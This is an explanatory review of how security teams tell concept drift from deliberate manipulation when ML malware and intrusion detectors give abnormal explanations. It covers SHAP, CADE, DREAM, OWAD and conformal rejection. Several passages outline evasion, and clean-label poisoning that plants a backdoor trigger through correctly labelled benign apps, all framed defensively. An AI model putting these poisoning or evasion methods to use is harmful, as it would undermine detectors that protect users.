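# Telling concept drift from deliberate manipulation when a security model's explanations look abnormal

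## What an anomalous explanation is and what can cause it

Malware detectors classify programs as harmful or harmless, and network intrusion detectors do the same for traffic. Many detectors of both kinds now use machine learning. Developers train a model on labelled files or connections, and the model then scores each new one. A score alone is hard to act on, so security teams often also run an explanation method, which lists the features that drove each verdict. If the explanation shows that a flashlight app scored high because it can send text messages, an analyst knows where to start looking.

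Sometimes a security model's explanations stop looking normal. A feature that never mattered before ranks first for one file, or the whole pattern shifts over a few weeks. The cause may be concept drift, meaning that software or traffic has changed since the model was trained, or someone may be manipulating the model. People usually assume drift and expect retraining on newer labelled data to fix it. If an attacker planted some of that data, however, retraining completes the attack. Security researchers have responded in four ways: some explain the change and retrain on it, some withhold the model's verdict without looking for a cause, some presume an attack until an analyst rules it out, and some look for a test that tells the causes apart. How well each approach works depends on what can make an explanation look abnormal.

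### From an app to a score to an explanation

Android apps show most clearly how a security model's input features are built. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) unpacked just over a million apps dating from 2013 to 2025 and read two parts of each. The manifest, where the developer declares what the app needs, supplied requested permissions, hardware requirements and the app's declared components. The disassembled code supplied calls to restricted or suspicious system functions and any web addresses written into it. Each distinct item became a feature, set to 1 if an app had it and 0 if not. This produced about 9.69 million features, and the team kept the 4,561 that varied enough across apps to be useful.

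Intrusion detectors often start from flows, which are records of single connections between two machines. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a system for spotting drifting samples, represented each flow with 83 features, most of them statistics about the connection. The security model receives a row of numbers like this and returns a score, often between 0 and 1, which a threshold turns into a verdict.

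An attribution is a number for each feature that measures how far it pushed the score up or down for one sample. The best-known method for computing attributions, SHAP, comes from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It obeys an additive rule:

φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x)

Here f(x) is the score of sample x, and φ₁ to φ_d are the attributions of its d features. The term φ₀ is the model's average score, which *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) defines as the expected prediction when one knows nothing about the sample. So the attributions add up to the score minus the average score.

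A hypothetical detector has an average score of 0.30 and uses two features: whether an app can send text messages, and whether its code contains an address on an unfamiliar domain. An app with both scores 0.80. Knowing only that the app can send text messages gives an expected score of 0.50, and knowing only that it contains the address gives 0.40. SHAP reveals the features in every possible order and averages what each one adds to the expected score. Text messaging adds 0.20 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, so its attribution is 0.30. The address adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, so its attribution is 0.20. The average score plus the two attributions equals the app's score, 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.80.

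Nobody can run through every possible order of thousands of features. TreeSHAP is a shortcut that still gives exact values for models built from decision trees, but the software has to approximate them for neural networks. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) used one model of each kind for this reason.

Attributions also depend on how the model's output is defined when some features are unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey, restates Lundberg and Lee's proof that only one set of attributions satisfies the additive rule and two further conditions: a feature that matches its reference value gets zero, and a feature that comes to contribute more in every combination cannot lose attribution. But the proof assumes one such definition of the output, and a different definition gives different attributions for the same app and model. The reference data also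 affect the attributions. If a security team updates the set of apps used to compute the average, and the average rises from 0.30 to 0.40, the attributions in the example must sum to 0.40 instead of 0.50, even though neither the app nor the model has changed.

Neural networks allow an alternative based on gradients, that is, on how steeply the score responds to a small change in each feature. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), starts from a baseline input x′ and moves in a straight line to the sample x, accumulating the gradient along the way:

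attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

These attributions also add up, but to the app's score minus the baseline's score. For an Android detector, the obvious baseline is an empty app with every feature set to 0. Against that baseline, a permission the app does not request always gets an attribution of zero. SHAP compares the app with an average app, so it can give weight to the absence of a permission. The same app's explanation can therefore look strange under one method and normal under the other.

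### One odd sample, or a window that has moved

An anomalous explanation is an attribution pattern unlike the patterns seen on reference data. It can belong to a single sample or a window of samples.

As an example of an anomalous explanation for a single sample, suppose the invented detector has more features and gives a second app the same score of 0.80. Text messaging and the address now contribute 0.05 between them, and the other 0.45 comes from a call into an advertising library that has never mattered before. Anyone monitoring only scores would miss this. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) presents a detector for such cases, which computes a SHAP "fingerprint" for each input to a network of connected devices and treats an unusual fingerprint as a sign of adversarial input. That inference is reliable only if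 little else makes fingerprints unusual.

*E2D2* (Nugraha and Bauschert, 2026) describes a system that takes network flows in windows of 500 and finds each feature's median attribution. It subtracts the feature's reference median, taken from an early, benign period, and divides the result by the feature's normal spread. It then averages the five largest shifts among the 20 features and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold. The system detected all four simulated changes: an infrastructure upgrade, a sudden change in user behaviour, a new attack and attackers changing their behaviour. Its F1 scores (a combined measure of missed and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.68 to 0.81. In its default setting it also raised about 45 false alarms per 100 windows without drift.

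Either kind of anomaly can occur without the other. One strange flow among 500 barely changes a median. A software framework update may change every app slightly, so that the window shifts but no single app stands out.

There is also no fixed level of normal change to measure against. Haque and colleagues listed the 100 most important features for each month of their Android data and compared neighbouring months. The Jaccard distance, which is the share of features in the combined list that appear in only one of the two months, stayed close to 0.9, meaning that the two lists shared roughly 18 features. They explained only 100 apps a month, so part of the turnover is probably sampling noise. Still, the same measure was lower and fell over time on an older Android dataset called API Graph, so an alarm threshold that suits one dataset could be useless on the other.

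### What can change an explanation

New benign software may well be the most common cause of anomalous explanations. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) compared the apps of each year up to 2025 with those of 2013 and found that benign apps had changed more than malware, most of all in how their functions call one another. They attribute this to changes in system interfaces, frameworks and development practice. The explanations changed too. Among the call-graph features, the share of attribution for Android's telephone functions fell from 14.3% on apps from 2014 to 4.8% on apps from 2018 to 2025, while the share for general graph statistics rose from 5.4% to 15.5%. These figures combine benign apps and malware, so benign change accounts for an unknown part of the shift.

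Haque and colleagues had suggested the opposite, that benign apps are the more consistent class, because their detectors' false-positive rate was low and stable. Both findings can hold, since benign apps can change a great deal without starting to look like malware. A detector's verdicts then stay correct even though the reasons behind them change.

New malware families, meaning groups of samples with shared behaviour, appear all the time. In the McNdroid data, 261 families turned up in 2019 that no earlier year contained. A family can also be present for years before it becomes common, as with dnotua, which had 2 samples in 2013 and 5,053 in 2018. *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (Chow, Kan and colleagues, 2023) examined why detectors degrade on a mobile-malware dataset. Its abstract in King's College London's *CYS Research Seminar* (2023) attributes most of the lost performance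 to the rise of two families.

Known malware families change too. Kamol and colleagues describe the example of GodFather, which steals banking credentials. Conventional malware of this type draws a fake screen over the bank's app. Recent GodFather variants instead run the real banking app inside a virtual environment that the attacker controls, and intercept what the user types. The purpose is the same, but the permissions, components and runtime behaviour that a detector can pick up have changed.

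Attackers can also target the model itself. In an evasion attack, they alter a malicious sample so that a trained model classifies it as benign. *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* tested evasion on two neural-network intrusion detectors, whose accuracy fell from about 96% on clean traffic to 61% and 51% under attack. The test gave the attacker full access to the model, which few real attackers have, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. The study also tested changes in the explanations as a secondary warning signal.

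Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker places samples in the training data so that the retrained model errs in the way the attacker wants. In clean-label poisoning, those samples carry their correct labels, and common labelling practice leaves room for this. Haque and colleagues, following earlier work, counted an app as benign if no antivirus engine on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it. An attacker could upload a harmless app with an unusual feature, and it would pass that check and enter the training set correctly labelled as benign. If enough such apps teach the model to treat the feature as a sign that an app is benign, the model has a backdoor, meaning that it gives the attacker's chosen verdict whenever the feature, called the trigger, is present. The trigger would probably carry much of the attribution in malware that uses it. A separate drift detector complicates things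 for both attacker and defender. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, showed that evasion and poisoning attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors that run beside them.

Finally, an explanation may look abnormal because of a fault in the analysis pipeline. Kamol and colleagues kept only apps for which unpacking, sandbox execution and graph construction had all succeeded, which cut their collection from about 1.5 million to 858,859. A live detector cannot discard two files in five, so it will sometimes score apps with many features missing, and that alone will make the attributions look odd. The explainer also adds some noise. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), tiny changes to the input were enough to replace one of the top five features in a typical case. Parsing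 failures can also be deliberate. The Android trojan SoumniBot scrambles its manifest so that analysis tools have trouble reading it, which an analyst could mistake for a broken parser.

### Drift, and how much of it reaches an explanation

A sample has features x and a true label y. P(x), which describes how common each combination of features is, can change over time. So can P(y|x), the probability that a sample with given features is malicious.

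*Measuring Concept Drift in Malware and Network Intrusion Detection Models* (Zhang, 2024) uses a toy ransomware detector whose two features are the number of disk writes and the complexity of the program's call graph. If ransomware starts writing ten times as much as before, P(x) has changed. If a backup program that writes just as heavily and has a similar call graph then becomes popular, feature values that used to indicate ransomware now often come from a harmless program, so P(y|x) has changed as well.

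The term "concept drift" has a narrow and a broad sense. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses it narrowly, for changes in behaviours themselves, and uses "data drift" for changes only in how often known behaviours occur. Malware researchers tend to use "concept drift" for any change over time in the data, or in the relation between features and labels, that makes a trained model less reliable. The broad sense is more practical for monitoring a live detector, because telling data drift from narrow concept drift requires labels that usually arrive late.

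The distinction still matters for reading explanations, because an attribution depends on the model, the sample and the reference data, but not on the true label. While the model stays frozen, P(y|x) can change completely without changing any explanation. The toy detector would keep attributing its high scores to disk writes and be wrong about every copy of the backup program. Its explanations would change only after retraining.

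*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) studied payment fraud, where the inputs shifted over time but two separate checks found no sign that P(y|x) had changed. Any change in the explanations therefore came without concept drift in the narrow sense. Explanations can also stay the same when the inputs shift. In *FMMO* (2026), a random forest kept the same top five features with the same average attributions on shifted data that a dedicated drift detector flagged, although the ranking did change in other runs. An anomalous explanation is evidence that the inputs, the model, the reference data or the explainer changed, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

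Drift can also be classified by whether the new samples belong to a known class. New-class drift comes from a class or malware family absent from the training data, while in-class evolution comes from a known one whose features have changed. *CADE* made this distinction for models that sort malware into families. It is less clear for a detector that only separates malware from benign files, because a new family still belongs to the malware class and new benign software has no family. The distinction remains useful to analysts because a new family needs labels for the first time, while an evolved one needs its existing labels updated.

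### Why "deliberate" does not mark the line

In malware, concept drift and deliberate change overlap, because nearly all malware evolution is deliberate. Haque and colleagues name the adaptive strategies of malware authors as the most significant source of concept drift, ahead of developers' habits and Android updates. Michel and colleagues call drift in attack detection "permanent, partly adversarial", and point out that attackers change tactics because security teams track them. If intent to escape detection were the criterion for manipulation, most malware drift would qualify, and the label would not help tell manipulation from drift.

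Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, describe three characteristics of adversarial drift. It changes only the malicious class. It depends on the deployed model, because the attacker studies that model before trying to get past it. It also aims to subvert the model, so drift counts as adversarial only if the model's performance drops.

In repacking, a malware author wraps the same program in a new layer of compression or encryption to get past antivirus products in general. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) lists packing among the ordinary forms of drift in malware. Only the malicious class changes, so the first mark is present. Dependence on the deployed model is missing, since the author would have made the same change if this particular detector had never existed. The aim is missing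 too, although the change can still make the detector less accurate. By these marks, repacking is drift even though it is deliberate. The classification is less clear if the author keeps repacking until no engine on a public scanning service flags the program and the detector happens to be one of those engines, because dependence on the model is a matter of degree.

Benign-looking samples planted as poison are the clearest case of manipulation, yet they fail the requirement that only malicious samples change, because the class that changes is the benign one. They aim to subvert the next version of the model, and they depend on the model or at least on how its owners collect and label training data. The failure reflects a limit of scope more than a mistake, since Sethi and Kantardzic were describing attacks on a model already in use, and poisoning targets the training that comes before. The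 requirement is also hard to check in practice. Knowing which class has changed takes labels, and if benign apps drift as much as Kamol and colleagues found, they will rarely be stable enough for a change confined to malware to stand out.

Manipulation differs from concept drift in its target. It is a change made to mislead the deployed model or its explanations, or to corrupt its training data, so it covers both evasion and poisoning. It does not include repacking an app to evade antivirus products in general. This definition depends on purpose, which is not an input to an attribution. Two apps with identical features get the same attributions from the same model, apart from explainer noise, whatever their authors intended.

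## The case for explaining the change and retraining on it

A security team may be able to deal with a change without knowing its purpose. Suppose a detector has to classify a new malware family, a new variant of a known family and a new legitimate messaging app. The repair is the same whether or not the software's developers knew about the detector. An analyst can examine each sample, label it correctly and add it to the training data, and the next version of the model should then handle similar samples.

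Teams also cannot ignore drift. Yang and colleagues trained one classifier on Android malware families and another on network traffic, and both averaged more than 99.7% accuracy on classes they were trained on. When the test data included a class absent from training, average accuracy fell to 62% on the Android data and 56% on the network traffic. Much of that drop is unavoidable, since a classifier with no label for a family misclassifies every sample of it. But every deployed classifier has the same problem when a new family appears.

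Retraining is limited by how many samples analysts can examine and label in a given period, called the labelling budget, so it matters which samples they pick. Chow and colleagues traced most of the performance loss they studied to two families, which suggests that a few well-chosen labels could recover much of it. A monitoring system such as CADE can help by ranking the samples most worth labelling and attaching a drift explanation to each, which is a short list of the features or behaviours that account for the flag.

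### How CADE finds a drifting sample

CADE works alongside a classifier that sorts samples into known classes, such as malware families. The simplest way to find unfamiliar samples, looking for low probabilities from the classifier, is unreliable because the probabilities add up to one over the known classes and so only compare those classes with one another. A sample from an unknown family can fit every known family badly and still get a high probability for the closest one. When Yang and colleagues tested this method, it found unseen Android families fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.91, but scored only 0.56 on network traffic.

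CADE instead measures how far a sample lies from each known class. Distances between rows of raw features are a poor guide, because they lose their meaning when there are many features, and the Android data had 1,340. CADE therefore begins by training an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each sample into a few numbers and rebuilds the original from them. It reduces the Android features to 7 numbers and the 83 features of a network flow to 3. Training minimises this loss:

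mean of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × mean of [(1 − yᵢⱼ) dᵢⱼ² + yᵢⱼ max(0, m − dᵢⱼ)²]

The term before the plus sign is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between a sample x and its rebuilt version x̂. The rest is the contrastive loss, which uses the training labels and the distance dᵢⱼ between the compressed versions of each pair of samples. If the two samples are in the same class, yᵢⱼ is 0 and the loss grows with the distance, so training pulls them together. If they are in different classes, yᵢⱼ is 1 and the loss grows as the distance falls below the margin m, so training pushes them apart. Yang and colleagues set m to 10 and the weight λ to 0.1. Two samples from different classes at a distance of 4 then contribute (10 − 4)² = 36 before weighting, and at a distance of 10 or more they contribute nothing.

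After training, each class should form a tight cluster in the compressed space. CADE averages the compressed samples of class i to get its centroid, measures how far each training sample lies from that centroid, and takes the median distance d̃ᵢ. Some classes are more spread out than others, so it also computes the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

MADᵢ = 1.4826 × median of |d − d̃ᵢ|

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the distances follow a normal distribution. A new sample at distance dᵢ from the centroid then gets the score

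Aᵢ = |dᵢ − d̃ᵢ| / MADᵢ

CADE computes this score for every known class and keeps the lowest. If even the lowest is above 3.5, the sample counts as drifting.

For example, suppose a family's training samples lie at a median distance of 1.0 from their centroid, with a MAD of 0.2. A new sample at distance 2.0 scores |2.0 − 1.0| / 0.2 = 5, which is above 3.5, so CADE flags it unless its score for another family is low enough to pass. If the family's distances varied more, with a MAD of 0.5, the same sample would score 2 and CADE would accept it.

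Because the score uses an absolute value, CADE can also flag samples that are unusually close to a centroid. A sample at distance 0.2 from the first family's centroid scores |0.2 − 1.0| / 0.2 = 4, so CADE would flag it. This probably does little harm, because CADE ranks flagged samples for the analyst by their distance to the nearest centroid, not by their score, so this sample would go to the bottom of the list.

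### Why CADE explains a distance

Once CADE has flagged a sample, it has to show the analyst which features make the sample unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues found that adapting a method for explaining classifiers rarely works for drifting samples. The adapted method looks for the smallest set of feature changes that moves a sample across the boundary into its nearest class. There are too few drifting samples to locate that boundary accurately, and many lie so far outside the class that no small set of changes moves them inside. If every change leaves the sample outside, the method can't identify which features matter.

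Distance measures the effect of every change. In the example above, the edge of the first family is at a distance of 1.7, where the score reaches 3.5. Suppose a flagged app is at a distance of 5. Removing its permission to send text messages reduces the distance to 3.5, and removing a Bluetooth permission reduces it to 4.9. Neither change moves the app across the edge, so a boundary test rates both as useless. The distances show that the text-message permission accounts for far more of the app's strangeness.

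CADE uses the training sample closest to the centroid of the nearest class as a reference. It replaces some of the drifting sample's features with the reference's values, compresses the result and measures its distance to the centroid again. It searches for the set of replacements that brings the sample closest to the centroid, with a penalty for large sets. CADE ignores features that have the same value in both samples. Trying every set would take too long, so CADE gives each feature a probability of replacement and adjusts the probabilities step by step.

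On samples from FakeDoc, an Android family kept out of training, replacing the features CADE chose cut the average distance from 5.36 to 0.07. A boundary-based method limited to the same number of features cut it only to 3.96. CADE's replacements moved 97.6% of the samples inside the nearest class, while the boundary-based method moved none. The results on network traffic were weaker. For an attack called Infiltration, the average distance fell from 11.7 to 2.3, but only 1.4% of the samples fell inside the nearest class. Although the features CADE chose accounted for most of the distance, replacing them would rarely have stopped a sample from being flagged.

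Yang and colleagues left SHAP out of the comparison, reasoning that methods with access to a model's internals usually do better. They also tested a gradient-based version, which performed about as well as choosing features at random. They suspect it did poorly because gradients capture only the effect of small changes, and a drifting sample needs large ones.

A standard explainer such as SHAP divides the classifier's score among the features, whereas CADE uses a different model to identify the features that separate a sample from the nearest class. An app can therefore have ordinary SHAP values and still get a long list of unfamiliar features from CADE.

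### Tests on Android apps, network traffic and a company's malware

The Android test used 3,317 samples from eight families in the Drebin dataset, which dates from 2010 to 2012. Yang and colleagues left each family out of training in turn and tested how well CADE detected it among newer samples of the other seven. CADE's F1 score averaged 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend, an earlier drift detector that compares a sample with training samples of the same class. On network traffic, with three kinds of attack left out in turn, CADE again averaged 0.96 and Transcend averaged 0.65.

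Those scores assume that the analyst works down the ranked list and stops at the best possible point, which nobody would know in practice. The order of the list matters more to an analyst, and CADE's order was much better than Transcend's. With the Iconosys family left out, the first 150 or so samples on CADE's list contained practically all of the new family and almost nothing else. On Transcend's list, it took about 350 samples to cover most of the family, and more than half of those were irrelevant.

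A test with the security company Blue Hexagon came closer to real conditions. The company supplied 20,613 Windows malware samples from 395 families, collected between August 2019 and February 2020. The researchers trained CADE on the largest families from the first four and a half months and tested it on the month that followed. When CADE was trained on 10 families and tested on data with 160 unseen families, it had an F1 score of 0.95 and detected samples from 153 of the unseen families.

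With 15 training families, the F1 score fell to 0.87 and CADE missed a fifth of the samples from new families. This was mainly because some new variants of known families lay further from the known families' centroids than the new families did. The test counted those variants as false alarms, although an analyst keeping a classifier up to date would probably want to label them too. Still, 15 families is few for a company whose collection held 395, and CADE did worse each time the number of training families increased.

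Only one of the experiments included retraining. The team trained a detector to separate Drebin malware from benign apps, then ran it on Marvin, a slightly newer Android collection, where its F1 score was 0.70. CADE picked 100 drifting samples from a separate part of Marvin, the team added them to the training data with their true labels, and the retrained detector scored 0.91. With 100 samples picked by Transcend instead, it scored 0.71. This is the best evidence in the paper for retraining on what a drift detector finds, though it would be stronger if the team had also tried 100 samples picked at random.

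The case studies examine whether the explanations make sense to a person. In one, CADE placed a FakeDoc sample nearest to the GingerMaster family and listed 42 features that set it apart from that family, 27 of them present in the app. Many concerned reading, writing and sending text messages. Another was permission to disable the lock screen, which would let the app send messages while the phone is locked. According to published reports, FakeDoc signs victims up to paid services by text message, which fits the listed features.

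CADE placed an Infiltration flow nearest to a denial-of-service attack and listed 18 features that set it apart, 17 of which Yang and colleagues judged sensible. Most of these described larger packets and quicker replies, which fit an intruder scanning a network better than a flood of requests that overwhelms its target. The exception was the timestamp, which reflected only that the two attacks took place at different times. This small error shows that the method lists whatever separates a sample from old data, including accidents of data collection.

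### Tying the explanation to the classifier

Because CADE doesn't use the classifier, a company can add it to an existing product without changing anything else. But it can flag changes that don't affect the classifier and miss ones that do. He, Lei and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this with *DREAM*, which was published at the CCS security conference in 2025.

They began by testing existing drift detectors on Android apps from 2016 to 2020, alongside a classifier that separates malware from benign apps. A sample counted as drifting if the classifier got it wrong. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a drifting sample gets a higher drift score than a non-drifting one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. CADE averaged 0.645, about the same as using the classifier's own probability, and scored 0.487 on apps from 2020. The test was hard for CADE, which was designed mainly to detect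 new families. Still, the results suggest that drift detectors, like classifiers, get worse over time and need retraining.

DREAM keeps CADE's contrastive autoencoder but gives part of its compressed representation a fixed meaning. Ten of the numbers in that representation each stand for a malicious behaviour, such as stealing private information, controlling the phone remotely or demanding a ransom, and the autoencoder learns to detect these behaviours from labelled examples. The remaining numbers have no fixed meaning and help separate the malware families.

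To check a new sample, DREAM compresses and rebuilds it, then runs both the original and the rebuilt version through the classifier. If the compressed version captures what matters about the sample, the two results should agree. The drift score is

−log M(x)[ŷ] − λ Σᵢ M(x)ᵢ log M(x̂)ᵢ

M(x)ᵢ is the probability the classifier assigns to family i, and ŷ is the family with the highest probability. The expression before the second minus sign is large when the classifier has low confidence in its prediction for the original sample. The sum grows as the rebuilt sample's probabilities differ more from the original's.

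Suppose there are two families, λ is 1, and the classifier gives the original sample probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The drift score is about 0.44 if the rebuilt sample gets 0.85 and 0.15, but about 1.22 if it gets 0.3 and 0.7, even though the classifier's confidence in the original is the same. DREAM needs no training data at this stage, which helps when a detector runs on a customer's own machines and the training set is too large or too sensitive to ship with it.

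Across two datasets and three classifiers, DREAM's AUC for unseen families was on average 12.0% higher than CADE's and 13.6% higher than the AUC from using the classifier's probability. Most of the advantage over CADE came from classifiers with complicated inputs. On the simplest classifier, which used permissions and suspicious function calls much like those in *LAMDA*, the two systems did about equally well.

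DREAM's larger change is to what happens after a sample is flagged. It explains a drifting sample by its behaviours as well as its features, so an analyst might learn that remote control sets the sample apart instead of reading through 42 permissions and function names. The analyst can then correct the family name and the list of behaviours. Retraining updates the classifier and the autoencoder together. Because the drift score depends on both, a corrected behaviour can also influence the classifier.

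He and colleagues compared this with ordinary retraining on family labels alone. The table gives the F1 scores for ordinary retraining and then for DREAM at three labelling budgets.

| Classifier's input | Dataset | 10 samples | 20 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and calls | Drebin | 0.17 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.93 | 0.92 → 0.98 |
| Permissions and calls | Malradar | 0.19 → 0.47 | 0.29 → 0.92 | 0.90 → 0.98 |
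| Call transitions | Drebin | 0.17 → 0.65 | 0.45 → 0.74 | 0.81 → 0.86 |
| Call transitions | Malradar | 0.48 → 0.65 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.82 → 0.84 |
| Instruction sequences | Drebin | 0.44 → 0.74 | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.89 → 0.96 |
| Instruction sequences | Malradar | 0.25 → 0.53 | 0.45 → 0.68 | 0.77 → 0.81 |

DREAM did better in every case, and the gain was largest when labels were scarce. The headline saving of 80% comes from the top row, where DREAM reached an accuracy of 0.9 with 20 labelled samples and ordinary retraining needed 100. That saving does not apply to every classifier, since neither method reached 0.9 at any budget tested when the input was call transitions.

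The budget is also measured in samples, not hours. The behaviour labels for the Malradar data came from threat reports on each family, and the researchers added labels for the same behaviours to the Drebin data. No analyst had to do the slow work of figuring out an unfamiliar program's behaviours from scratch. So the saving in labelled samples is well supported, but whether analysts would save time is still a guess.

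DREAM's extra labels seem to help when analysts mislabel samples. With a budget of 50 samples and 6% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 0.76 with ordinary retraining and 0.98 with DREAM. With 10% wrong, the figures were 0.77 and 0.96. The scores fluctuate a little as the error rate rises, so the exact gaps matter less than DREAM staying above 0.9 throughout.

Later work on Windows malware supports the view that retraining on new labels alone is inefficient. According to *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* (2025), current retraining methods fall short when drifted samples are scarce, because the model needs to learn features that stay consistent before and after the drift. Otherwise it keeps relying on features that helped with the old samples but are missing from the new ones. The paper's method trains the model to find the shared features, using graphs of how control passes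 between parts of a program.

### When the model has seen only normal activity

CADE and DREAM both need labelled classes to measure drift against. Many intrusion detectors have none, because they learn only normal activity and flag any deviation from it as an attack. Such a detector doesn't become outdated when attackers change their methods, because it never learned the old ones, but it is more vulnerable to changes in normal activity. A software patch, a new device or a new protocol can cause many false alarms.

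*Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents OWAD, a system for this situation. It uses four steps to compare an older batch of activity, which the model already handles, with a newer one.

OWAD first calibrates the detector's outputs. Raw outputs tend to bunch together, so nearly everything scores between 0.9 and 1.0 and a difference of 0.07 has no clear meaning. Calibration spreads them out so they work more like probabilities. OWAD then tests statistically whether the calibrated outputs of the two batches follow the same distribution. If they do, it leaves the model unchanged.

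If they differ, OWAD looks for the samples that account for the difference. It tries to reproduce the new distribution using as many old samples and as few new ones as possible, because analysts have already checked the old ones. In the paper's illustration, each batch has five samples. OWAD keeps three old samples and adds two new ones, so an analyst has to label two samples instead of five. The explanation consists of examples rather than features. The two old samples left out show what is no longer normal, and the two new ones show what has become normal.

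The analyst removes any real attacks from the new samples, and OWAD updates the model on what remains. To keep the model from forgetting older behaviour that is still normal, OWAD estimates how much each parameter matters for recognising that behaviour and penalises changes to the important ones. The samples OWAD kept then serve as the old batch in the next round.

Han and colleagues tested OWAD on network traffic, system logs and logins within company networks, and ran an initial deployment on the logs of an electric power control system. They report that it adapted better and needed fewer labels than the existing methods they compared it with, including CADE. Comparing whole batches probably helps, because a patch can shift a whole window of traffic without making any single connection stand out, which would leave CADE with little to flag.

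Han and colleagues point out that a detector trained only on normal activity cannot distinguish a harmless change from a real attack, since both are departures from what it has learned. OWAD therefore has an analyst label the selected samples before the model learns from them. If an intruder's activity is among those samples and the analyst mistakes it for a new kind of maintenance traffic, the update will train the model to accept it.

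### Retraining before the errors start

Explanations may also help a team decide when to retrain. Many drift detectors raise an alarm when the error rate rises, by which time the classifier is already letting malware through or blocking legitimate programs. In *Towards Explainable Drift Detection and Early Retrain in ML-based Malware Detection Pipelines* (DIMVA 2025), Tripathi, Gomes and Botacin look for an earlier sign. They distinguish changes in the malware or benign software from a classifier that separated the two incorrectly from the start, for instance because its training data were too few or unrepresentative.

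Their system adds one extra model for malware and one for benign software. Each learns what the main classifier recognises within that class. If errors rise while the extra models still recognise the samples, the main classifier's decision boundary was in the wrong place. If an extra model fails to recognise many samples while errors stay low, the class has changed but the change has not yet reduced accuracy.

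The system then checks whether the main classifier's confidence is falling. If confidence averages 80% on the familiar samples and 60% on the unfamiliar ones, the class is moving towards the decision boundary, and the team should retrain now. If it averages 80% on both, retraining can wait. In more than 5,000 runs on two Android datasets, Tripathi and colleagues found that this approach improved detection with fewer rounds of retraining. It depends on true labels arriving promptly.

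### What the analyst still has to supply

All of these systems explain a change by describing it. Yang and colleagues list attacker mutation, organic changes in behaviour and previously unknown system bugs as possible causes of drift, and present explanation as a way to work out which one is responsible. But CADE produces a list of features, from which the analyst must infer the cause.

One of the CADE case studies concerns Tinba, a Windows trojan that steals banking details. Blue Hexagon suggested adding it to the test because it had a record of evading detectors based on machine learning. CADE placed Tinba nearest to a family called Wabot and listed 45 features that set it apart, including a setting that lets a program use more than two gigabytes of memory and signs of UPX, a common tool for compressing programs. The researchers suggest that the memory setting partly explains Tinba's success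 at evasion, since 64-bit compilers turn it on by default and most Windows malware is 32-bit. That may be right, but the setting doesn't show intent, because a developer who had simply switched to a newer compiler would leave the same trace as one who had studied the detector and picked the setting to get past it.

For retraining on Tinba, it hardly matters whether the change is drift or deliberate manipulation, because the sample is malware either way and the right label improves the next model. The argument for explaining and retraining is strongest in cases like this, where a new or altered family needs a correct label, and most of the evidence from CADE and DREAM concerns such cases.

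The argument fails against clean-label poisoning, where correct labels are not enough. An analyst who carefully examines the planted app will only confirm that it is benign, and retraining on it does what the attacker wanted. Yang and colleagues state that CADE assumes training data free of mislabelled and poisoned samples, and He and colleagues leave intentional attacks outside the scope of DREAM. The noise test in *DREAM* shows that its retraining can tolerate some wrong labels, but the test doesn't cover clean-label attacks, in which every label is correct.

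The assumption also matters more because these systems need so few samples. In the Marvin test, 100 well-chosen samples were enough to change a detector's performance sharply. When analysts label flagged samples and add them to the next model's training data, the most unfamiliar samples are the most likely to be included. If an attacker can get samples flagged, a few of them could also have a large effect.

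## The case for rejecting unfamiliar samples without asking the cause

A security team can limit the damage from a strange sample without knowing what made it strange. If a detector's verdict on a new app is probably wrong, acting on it does harm whether the app belongs to a new malware family, uses a new software framework or contains changes an attacker made to fool the model. The team can instead reject the sample, which means withholding the verdict and sending the sample for other treatment, usually human review. To do this, the team only needs to know when the verdict is unreliable.

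Rejection asks for less than CADE or DREAM. Nobody has to infer a cause from a list of features before the system can respond.

The best-known rejection systems in malware research use conformal evaluation. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) used it to spot ageing classifiers before their performance drops. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) gave it a firmer theory and introduced a much faster version, Transcendent, presented at a security conference in 2022.

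### Measuring how badly a sample fits

Conformal evaluation starts with a non-conformity measure, a function that scores how different a sample is from a set of earlier samples. Most classifiers already compute something that can serve as this measure. A model that compares samples with the centre of each class can use the distance to the centre. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, can use the share of trees that vote against the predicted class.

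The raw score means little on its own, so the method compares it with the scores of samples whose class is known. A new sample's p-value for a class is the share of that class's samples that are at least as odd:

p = (number of samples in the class that score at least as high as the new one) / (number of samples in the class)

Suppose a detector classifies a new app as benign. Of 200 known benign apps, 6 fit the benign class as badly as the new app or worse, so the new app's p-value for that class is 6/200 = 0.03. Of 100 known malware samples, 1 fits the malware class as badly as the new app or worse, so its p-value for that class is 1/100 = 0.01. The app's credibility is its p-value for the predicted class, 0.03. Its confidence is one minus the highest p-value for any other class, 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

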